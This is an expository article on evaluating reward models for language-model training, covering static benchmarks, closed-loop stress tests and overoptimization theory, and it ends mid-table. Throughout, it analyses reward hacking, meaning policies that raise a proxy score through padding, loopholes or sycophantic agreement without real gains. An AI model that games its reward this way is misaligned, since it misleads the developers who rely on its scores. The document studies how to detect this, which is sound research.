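# Testing reward models by training a policy against them before use

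## Reward models, fixed-data tests and tests by training

A reward model is a computer model that scores the outputs of an AI system, such as answers to questions. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to adjust a language model until its answers score higher. The score is a substitute for the answer's quality, which nobody can compute directly, so before relying on a reward model, developers want to know whether higher-scoring answers really are better. They can use static evaluation, in which the reward model scores a fixed collection of answers whose quality people have already settled. Or they can run a closed-loop stress test, in which they train a language model on the scores as a trial and check with a separate measure whether its answers improve.

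### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the output, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key or by running code against its tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most work on aligning AI systems with human values as cases where no such checker exists. In these cases, developers have to train a reward model on judgements of quality. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which provides the reward, except that here people's preferences determine what is rewarded.

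Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, so the training data usually consist of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. The record contains the prompt *x*, the preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and the less preferred answer *y<sub>l</sub>*.

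To get from such records to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *r(x, y)* is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a person prefers *y<sub>w</sub>* to *y<sub>l</sub>* is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

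Suppose the two answers score 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 82% that a person prefers the first. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of log(1 + e<sup>r(x,y_l) − r(x,y_w)</sup>) over all pairs. In the example, this loss is 0.20 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 1.70 if the annotator preferred the second, so the loss is much larger when the reward model is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right.

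The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a single score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and adding 100 to every score would not change the result. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the data also don't determine how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another.

To build a reward model, developers commonly start from a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model on the comparisons.

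### Outcome models, process models and judges

Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, sort reward models by how much of an answer each score covers. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a complete solution ends in the right answer. A process reward model scores every step of the reasoning, and developers combine the step scores into one number, such as by taking the lowest or the last. An outcome model is easier to build but can reward a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. A process model gives more detailed feedback but needs labels for each step, which are expensive when people write them and often unreliable when programs do.

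An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade outputs, and it can serve as a reward model without a special scoring layer. It may write a critique first or just state which of two answers is better. The largest developers now rely on such judges. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced single-number reward models for its V4 model with a judge that follows a written rubric, and the model being trained acts as that judge. Known weaknesses of LLM judges include overconfidence and sensitivity to the order of the options.

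### How the scores change a language model

In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training shifts probability towards answers with high scores. The standard objective, in the form that Liu and colleagues give, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

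Here *ρ* is the distribution of prompts, *π* the policy and *π<sub>ref</sub>* a fixed reference, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, whose strength *τ* the developers choose. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. For each answer sampled from the current policy, the answer's probability under that policy is divided by its probability under the reference, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged over many answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the policy's answers are typically 22,000 times as probable as they were under the reference, the policy has moved about 10 nats. The penalty discourages the policy from giving unusual answers on which the reward model may be wrong, but it does not correct the reward model.

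Two algorithms for pursuing this objective are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of high-scoring answers and clips each update to keep changes to the policy small. It also trains an auxiliary model to predict rewards, which makes learning more stable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use this auxiliary model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and the differences are +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The original version also divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores. Training then makes the first two answers more likely and the others less likely. If all four score the same, the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

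A reward model can also improve answers without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces *n* answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger *n* makes the batch more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model overrates.

That second possibility exists in training as well. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, and a policy can raise it without serving the intended goal, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers that score well with a reward model and badly with people. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training makes padded answers more likely if padding raises the score.

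### Scoring a reward model on fixed data

The most common test of a reward model uses a fixed set of prompts and no policy. Researchers pair each prompt with two answers, one of which they have established to be better, and the reward model scores both. In *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark of this kind, a pair counts as a win if the better answer gets the higher score, and accuracy is the percentage of wins.

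| Prompt | Score of better answer | Score of worse answer | Win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | −2.0 | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | no |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | yes |

Four wins out of five is an accuracy of 80%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. The narrow win on prompt 2 counts as much as the wide win on prompt 1. The better answer to prompt 3 scored below the worse answer to prompt 4, but this does not affect the accuracy because the test, like the training data, only compares answers to the same prompt.

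*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. If prompt 2 in the table had two more wrong answers and one of them scored 1.6, the reward model would get that prompt wrong. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and most of the prompts are questions people had asked chatbots. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. One domain is scored differently because its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers.

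Static evaluation takes little compute, is repeatable, and has every reward model score the same answers. Malik and colleagues tested more than a hundred reward models with theirs. The fixed answers also limit the evaluation, because they come from people and whichever language models the researchers had available, and they don't change in response to the scores. Malik and colleagues call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

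### Closing the loop

The term "closed loop" comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control textbook by Åström and Murray, calls a system closed loop if its parts connect in a cycle and influence each other, and open loop if something breaks the cycle. A boiler on a timer is open loop because it burns for an hour whether the house is cold or hot. Adding a thermostat makes the system closed loop, because the boiler's heat changes the temperature, which determines whether the boiler keeps burning.

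Static evaluation is open loop because the scores do not affect which answers the reward model scores next. In training, the scores change the policy, which then writes the next answers to be scored. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's training runs, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts at every step, so the reward model had scored 25,600 answers after 100 steps. Nearly all of these came from a policy that earlier scores had already changed. Answers from the current policy are called on-policy, and no dataset fixed in advance can contain them.

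In a standard closed loop, as IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* describes it, a controller compares a measurement of the output with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. The reward model is the only measuring instrument in the training loop, so the loop can't detect the reward model's errors, just as a thermostat with a faulty sensor keeps a room at the wrong temperature while displaying the right one. Developers usually watch the average reward and the KL divergence during training, but *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both can look normal while the quality of the answers declines. The stress test exists because detecting such a decline requires a separate measure of quality.

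A closed-loop stress test does this in five steps:

1. Freeze the reward model. Its parameters stay fixed during the whole run, so that a rise in the scores can only come from a change in the answers.
2. Choose a trial policy. It can be much smaller than the language model for which the developers intend the reward.
3. Train the trial policy on the scores, with PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm, and with no other signal of quality.
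4. Measure quality separately at intervals. The reference measure may be a known reward, a set of correct answers, a stronger judge or human ratings, and it must not influence the training.
5. Compare the two curves, proxy reward and reference measure, over the course of the run.

If developers learned the reward alongside a policy, they need to test it with a new policy, because the old one may have explored only the outputs on which the reward happens to work. In a retraining test, which some papers call relearning, they freeze the reward and train a policy on it from a fresh start.

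Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment contains all five steps. Their reward model, a language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, stayed frozen. They used a variant of GRPO to train the trial policy, a small open language model called Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. During the run, a program checked every answer against the answer key and logged the result, but the result was not used in training. In a separate test on 500 held-out problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% as the reward also rose. The run was fairly short, and the company that built the reward model conducted the test.

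If the proxy reward keeps rising while the reference measure falls, the run has entered overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a recent case in which an LLM judge supplied the reward and a separate "gold" rater supplied the reference. A gold reward model is one, usually larger, that an experiment treats as the true reward. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are not comparable, so only the direction of each change is meaningful. The gold rater is also a stand-in for human judgment, so a lower gold rating does not prove that people would like the answers less.

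### What deployment means for a reward model

Developers deploy a reward model when they start using it as the target of a full training run or as the guide in a search such as best-of-n. This is earlier than for most software, which is deployed when it is released to users. The search may happen inside a finished product, but a training run ends weeks or months before anyone outside the company sees the result, and by then the reward model's errors have become part of the policy. A stress test before deployment therefore takes place after the reward model is built but before its first serious use, when a bad result wastes one trial run. It does not replace the safety tests that a finished language model undergoes before release. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026), a paper on process reward models, recommended closed-loop stress-testing before deployment in this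 sense.

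## Theory: why high accuracy on fixed data does not guarantee a good policy

The outputs in a static evaluation come from a different distribution than those in a training run, where the reward model's scores help shape what the policy produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the difference between a reward model's quality on the comparison data and its quality on the optimized policy's outputs the "reward-model generalization gap". The gap appears when the policy produces styles or lengths, or exploits loopholes, that were rare in the data, because the reward model then has to extrapolate.

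Many machine learning systems meet unfamiliar data in use, but a reward model's errors help to select that data. A program that reads X-rays may do worse in a new hospital, but its errors don't affect which patients arrive there. When a reward model scores a bad answer too high, however, training makes the policy give that answer more often. Training also makes underrated good answers rarer, which does little harm as long as the policy has other good answers to give. Overrated answers therefore accumulate, and the average error on the policy's outputs grows even though the reward model has not changed.

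### A flaw in one output out of a thousand

Suppose the starting policy produces a flawed output with probability 0.001 and a sound one otherwise. The reward model gives every sound output a score of 0 and the flawed one a score of 1, so it overrates the flawed output by at least 1 point. To measure accuracy, a researcher draws pairs of outputs at random. The reward model gets a pair wrong only if exactly one output is flawed, which happens with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%. If it ranks all other pairs correctly, its accuracy is 99.8%.

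Now a developer trains the policy on these scores with a KL penalty. Most papers write β for the strength of the penalty, which appeared as τ in the objective above. That objective has an exact solution, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, state as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Under the penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). In the example, this factor is 1 for sound outputs and e<sup>1/β</sup> for the flawed output.

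| β | Factor for the flawed output | Its share after training | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.145 | about 1,000 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |

The reward model is the same in every row, and so is its accuracy of 99.8%. Only the strength of the penalty differs.

The row at 50% follows a general rule. If the reward model scores a flawed output *a* points above the sound ones and the output starts with probability *p*, a policy that switched to it completely would gain about *a* in score and pay a penalty of β ln(1/*p*). The two balance when

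$$\beta \approx \frac{a}{\ln(1/p)},$$

and at this value the flawed output makes up about half of what the policy produces. Rarity enters only through its logarithm, so it gives less protection than one might expect. If the flaw occurred once in a million outputs instead of once in a thousand, accuracy on random pairs would be 99.9998%, but the critical β would fall only from 0.145 to 0.072. A flaw that is a thousand times rarer and overrated by 2 points instead of 1 is exactly as dangerous as the original.

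*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for a model with one good output and many rare bad ones, and also measures the effect on a real language model. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. It chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The researchers scored the answers with an LLM judge instructed to reward agreement with the user. With only two possible outputs per question, they could calculate the optimal policy without training it. At a penalty of β = 0.25 in the notation used here, that policy chose the wrong answer 37.7% of the time. The experiment shows how much a small share of bad answers can grow under a moderate penalty. It doesn't show how often judges have such a bias, because this judge was biased by design.

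Other static measures have the same weakness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs in which the score correlates positively with true quality under the starting policy. Optimization still shifts the policy towards an output that started with a probability of 2% and scores highly because of an irrelevant feature.

### Errors among the highest scores

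Accuracy gives every wrongly ranked pair the same weight, whereas the exponential factor in the optimal policy gives most of the weight to outputs with high scores. To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the starting policy's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model misplaces outputs without changing the overall spread of scores. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the average true quality after training is weighted by e<sup>u/β</sup>, where *u* is an output's score. At β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the top-scoring tenth and fewer than 1% from the bottom half.

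Their formula can be used to compare two bad reward models at β = 0.02, where the trained policy has a KL divergence of about 2.9 nats from the starting policy. The first reward model ranks the worse half of all outputs correctly and the better half in reverse order. Its accuracy on random pairs is 75%, because it fails only when both outputs come from the better half, but a policy trained on it beats the starting policy just 52% of the time. The second ranks the best tenth correctly and everything below in reverse. Its accuracy is 19%, far worse than guessing, yet a policy trained on it wins 97% of the time, compared with 98% for a perfect reward model. The calculation assumes for convenience that quality is evenly spread, and real reward models do not fail in such neat patterns. Still, it shows that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy.

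It also explains why the relevant errors are hard to find with fixed data. The starting policy rarely produces high-scoring outputs, so a random sample contains few of them. In the trivia experiment, 97% of random draws from the language model were correct answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues estimate that they would have needed more than 14,000 draws to collect every wrong answer at least once. When they instead computed which outputs an optimized policy might favour and drew from those, 450 draws were enough. A fixed dataset built this way can catch the errors, but nobody can build it before the reward model exists.

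### From small error to large regret

A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best attainable value of the true objective. A reward model can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) named this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

What separates the two quantities is how far training moves the policy from the data, and Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound in these terms. Let *J*<sub>proxy</sub> be the policy's objective according to the reward model *r̂* and *J*<sub>true</sub> its objective according to the true reward *r*\*. Let *D*<sub>train</sub> be the distribution of the reward model's training data and *D*<sub>π</sub> the distribution of the policy's outputs. Then

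$$\big|J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{true}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\mathrm{train}})}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

The right-hand factor is the typical size of the reward model's error on its own data. The left-hand factor, the coverage coefficient, measures how much the policy can magnify that error. It is the root mean square, over the data, of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the data. It equals 1 when the policy matches the data and grows as the policy moves to outputs that are rare in the data.

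Suppose the overrating in the worked example is exactly 1 point. The typical error on the starting policy's outputs is then √0.001, or 0.032. At β = 0.1 the coverage coefficient is 30, so the bound is 0.032 × 30 = 0.96. The actual gap is also 0.96, because 96% of the trained policy's outputs score a point too high. The bound therefore equals the actual gap in the worst case, where all the error is on outputs that training favours.

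The theorem assumes that a true reward exists, that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the data gives a positive probability to everything the policy can produce, with a finite coverage coefficient. Tang and colleagues add that the error in the formula is usually unobservable, because preference labels show which answer people like better, not the true reward. A developer therefore cannot calculate a guarantee from benchmark accuracy alone.

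With a finite number of possible outputs, a sufficiently small error guarantees a small gap. The coverage coefficient is at most 1/√*p*<sub>min</sub>, where *p*<sub>min</sub> is the probability of the rarest output in the data. In the worked example that limit is 32, so an error below 0.003 would keep the gap below 0.1 for every possible policy. For a language model, the limit is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible answers of 100 tokens, so some are too improbable for any measurable error rate to rule out a large gap. For any reward model error above zero on the data, one can construct a mismatch by placing a flaw on a sufficiently rare output and optimizing the policy hard enough.

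A KL penalty changes this result by limiting how strongly the policy can be optimized. The penalty appears in both objectives and cancels in their difference, but it keeps the coverage coefficient down. If scores span a range of 1 point, the optimal policy can make no output more than e<sup>1/β</sup> times as probable as before. At β = 0.1, the average error can therefore grow by a factor of at most 22,026. Guaranteeing that it stays below 0.1 would require an average error of less than five millionths at the start. Raising β to 1 reduces the factor to 2.7, but it also limits improvement, because good outputs cannot become more than 2.7 times as probable either.

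The KL divergence between a policy and its starting point is an unreliable warning sign during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that if the reward model's errors lie within a range of width *M*, the gap between score and true reward cannot change by more than *M*√(KL/2) from its starting value. This limit reaches the full width *M* once the policy has moved 2 nats, so it is useful only for very short runs. In an example Wahi constructs, a policy 0.013 nats from the start has a larger gap than one 0.28 nats away, because the nearer policy has moved towards an overrated output and the other has moved away from it.

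### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can fail even if it doesn't overrate any outputs, because policies learn from differences between scores. If one reward model scores three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, both rank the answers identically and have the same accuracy on any dataset of pairs of these answers. But the second model gives the policy a much weaker training signal because its scores are so close together.

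Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. It is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's outputs for a prompt. They prove that the time until the true reward has risen by a set amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

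where π<sub>0</sub> is the policy at the start of training. The variance of the second set of scores above is 1,600 times smaller than that of the first, which makes this minimum time about 12 times as long. The proof covers language models in general but assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

They prove a stronger result for a simplified policy in which every output has its own adjustable parameter. A perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve this policy, while another that ranks almost every pair wrongly improves it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good output much higher than all the others. Multiplying all scores by a constant to raise their variance may not help, because it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it did not change the results in preliminary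 experiments.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They relabelled the comparisons in a public dataset, UltraFeedback, using ArmoRM's scores. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs from Pythia-2.8B, the small language model they later meant to train as the policy. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by taking the true reward and dividing its scores by 1,000 for half of the prompts. All rewards were on a common scale.

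| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
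| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. But with longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could decline. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence.

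After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with that increase, at −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback and −0.28 when measured on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations are partly a result of the experiment's design, which used only a handful of reward models, including one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. With a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, the correlation fell to 0.41 for variance alone but only to 0.89 for the average. The evidence for considering both properties is therefore stronger than the evidence for considering variance alone.

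The weakness is also specific to training. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, however close together its scores are, because this method only picks the output with the highest score.

### Why a result belongs to a pair

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. For example, a reward model might clearly separate poor essays from mediocre ones but give nearly equal scores to all good ones. Training against it would quickly improve a policy that writes poor essays but hardly improve one that already writes good ones. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models trains a policy faster can depend on the starting policy. One reward model can be fast for one group of starting policies and arbitrarily slow for another, while the other reward model does the reverse, even when all these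 policies begin with the same average true reward.

They checked this with four public reward models, whose scores on *RewardBench* ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model that led to the highest true reward differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. It did not produce the largest gain in true reward because it was inaccurate.

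The effect of an overrated flaw depends on the policy in the same way. Suppose that, before training, a small trial policy produces the flawed output of the worked example once in a million outputs, and the large policy the reward model is intended for produces it once in a thousand. With the same reward model and β = 0.1, the optimal trial policy would produce it about 2% of the time and the optimal large policy 96%.

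A ranking of reward models is therefore incomplete if it does not specify a policy, because the policy also helps determine the outcome. Similarly, the result of a closed-loop stress test describes a reward model together with a trial policy, and applying it to a different policy requires a further argument.

### How far the argument reaches

Most of these results prove that a reward model with high accuracy can still have bad consequences, but they do not show how common such reward models are. Static evaluation remains a sensible first filter, because in the bound of Tang and colleagues, halving the reward model's error halves the largest possible gap for a given policy.

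A training run does not necessarily answer the questions static evaluation leaves open. The worked example describes the optimum of the training objective, which a real run may never reach. Razin and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their experiments, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At that value, the optimal policy in the worked example would produce almost entirely flawed outputs, but their runs lasted at most six epochs.

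*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why the distance between a run and its optimum matters. It proves that if the reward model errs only on outputs that are very improbable at the start, the policy stays close for a limited time to the one that the true reward would have produced. The push an output receives in each update is proportional to its current probability, so a rare output gains probability slowly at first, however high its score. The starting probability that the theorem allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

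In the simplest version of their setting, with one sound output, one flawed output and no KL penalty, a flawed output that starts with probability p takes roughly 1/(2*p) units of time to make up half of the total. That is about 500 units for a probability of 0.001 and 500,000 for one in a million. The time a flaw takes to take over therefore depends on its rarity itself, whereas the penalty strength at which it takes over depends on the logarithm of its rarity. A short trial run can end well before the appearance of a flaw that would dominate a longer run. It can also miss the flaw because the policy never samples it.

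Shang and colleagues class such errors as benign for the run in question, and they identify other errors that help. If the policy often gives a mediocre answer and seldom an excellent one, an accurate reward can keep it near the mediocre answer for a very long time. Underrating the mediocre answer lets the policy find the better one. An error may therefore be harmful, harmless or useful depending on the starting policy and the length of training, and a good result from one run does not prove that the reward model's scores are correct.

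A calculation by Wahi shows how a training run can mislead if it stops early. The starting policy has five possible outputs and produces a worthless one half the time. The reward model orders most of the outputs correctly but gives its two highest scores to poor ones, which the starting policy produces a combined 4% of the time. Its accuracy on random pairs of different outputs is 94%. As the penalty weight β falls, the optimal policy first stops producing the worthless output, and the average true reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.67. The policy then shifts to the two overrated outputs, and at β = 0.05 the true reward has dropped to 0.40 while the reward model's score is still rising. Researchers who stopped near the peak would have seen the true reward more than double.

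## Correlation studies: do benchmark scores predict trained policies?

To test how well benchmark scores predict training results, researchers score a group of reward models on fixed data, use each model to train a policy or select outputs, and correlate the scores with the quality of the results. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if quality rises in a straight line with the score, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if quality falls in a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values, so it depends only on how well the two rankings agree.

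### Two studies from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two answers in *RewardBench* was better. They also optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO without a KL penalty. The outcome measure was the resulting gain in gold reward, divided by the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly with the same settings.

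Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, although many researchers would call such values moderate or strong. More importantly, they found that reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

They compared this scatter with a simple model in which a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Accuracy then determines how much of a gain in score is real. They solved the relation numerically, but it also has an exact form. If *A* is the accuracy as a fraction, the real share of any gain is

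$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi (A - \tfrac12)\big).$$

About a tenth of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. The true reward never falls in this model, however strong the optimization, but in the best-of-n experiments it sometimes did. When the reward model with unflipped labels served as gold, the gold score hardly declined as *n* grew. When the reward model with 15% flipped labels served as gold, the score declined noticeably under nearly all proxies, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent noise can't explain such a decline, so some of the errors must have been of another kind, which accuracy did not distinguish from independent noise.

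The experiment flips labels at random, which mostly adds noise, whereas human labels in practice often contain consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers. The 90 pairs also come from only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

The second study measured the outcome with human votes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that a full training run is the gold standard for judging a reward model but is too expensive for routine use. Their substitute, Preference Proxy Evaluations, computes 12 metrics in 12 domains. Seven domains are categories within a set of 16,038 human votes comparing answers from 20 language models. The other five are existing benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers.

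To validate the metrics, the researchers trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using a different leading reward model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model using fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Before this training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring one with another at a randomly drawn rank. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

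Accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings better than any other single measure. Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models as a whole barely predicted the ratings, and scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with them. However, the nine reward models were all among the high scorers on *RewardBench*, and even a useful benchmark can predict poorly within such a narrow range of scores.

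Human votes are a better reference measure than another reward model, but this was not a closed-loop test, because no reward model scored the output of a policy that its own scores had changed. The reward models finished scoring before DPO training began, and all 128,000 answers came from the untrained model. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm such as PPO may lead to more overoptimization or require different qualities in the reward model.

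### Best-of-n and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues compared *RewardBench 2* scores with results from both methods, using the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. For best-of-n, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models scored these answers, and the researchers graded the highest-scoring one as the policy's response to that prompt. The average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

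This is the largest study of its kind, but its choice of policy helped produce the high correlation of 0.87. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models and found that too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice among them to matter much. The correlation therefore applies to a policy whose answers vary widely in quality.

For PPO they used 17 reward models and graded the trained policies on nine sets of tasks, where the starting policy averaged 54.1.

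| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Average with best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the policy, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but with flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Related to the policy, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

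The last two columns cover different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

In the first group, benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the PPO results span only 1.2. The best policy of all came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest in the group. Among reasonably good reward models, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. The benchmark did identify the reward models with flipped labels, one of which reduced the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

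The three reward models in the bottom row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best of the 17 at choosing among finished answers, but they barely improved the policy when it was trained against them. They also scored high on *RewardBench* and two other benchmarks. The mismatch between these reward models and the policy looks small, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same base model. Malik and colleagues repeated the training runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap. A mismatch in prompts did less damage.

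The experiment does not establish why the mismatch matters, but it is consistent with the proof by Razin and colleagues that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. Reward variance, which their theory links to the speed of learning, is one property that accuracy does not measure. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model from a model related to their policy, using the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

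For each reward model, they reported only the policy's best training checkpoint. This is reasonable for developers who can stop a run at the right moment, but it removes overoptimization from the results. A reward model whose policy peaked at 60 and then collapsed would look the same as one whose policy stayed at 60.

### Static tests that measure more than accuracy

If accuracy predicts training poorly, a better static measure might do the job. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, make the strongest claim for one. They studied LLM judges that explain their reasoning before naming the better of two answers, and began with two whose accuracy was nearly identical:

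| Judge | *HelpSteer3* | *RewardBench 2* | Preference Proxy Evaluations (human votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
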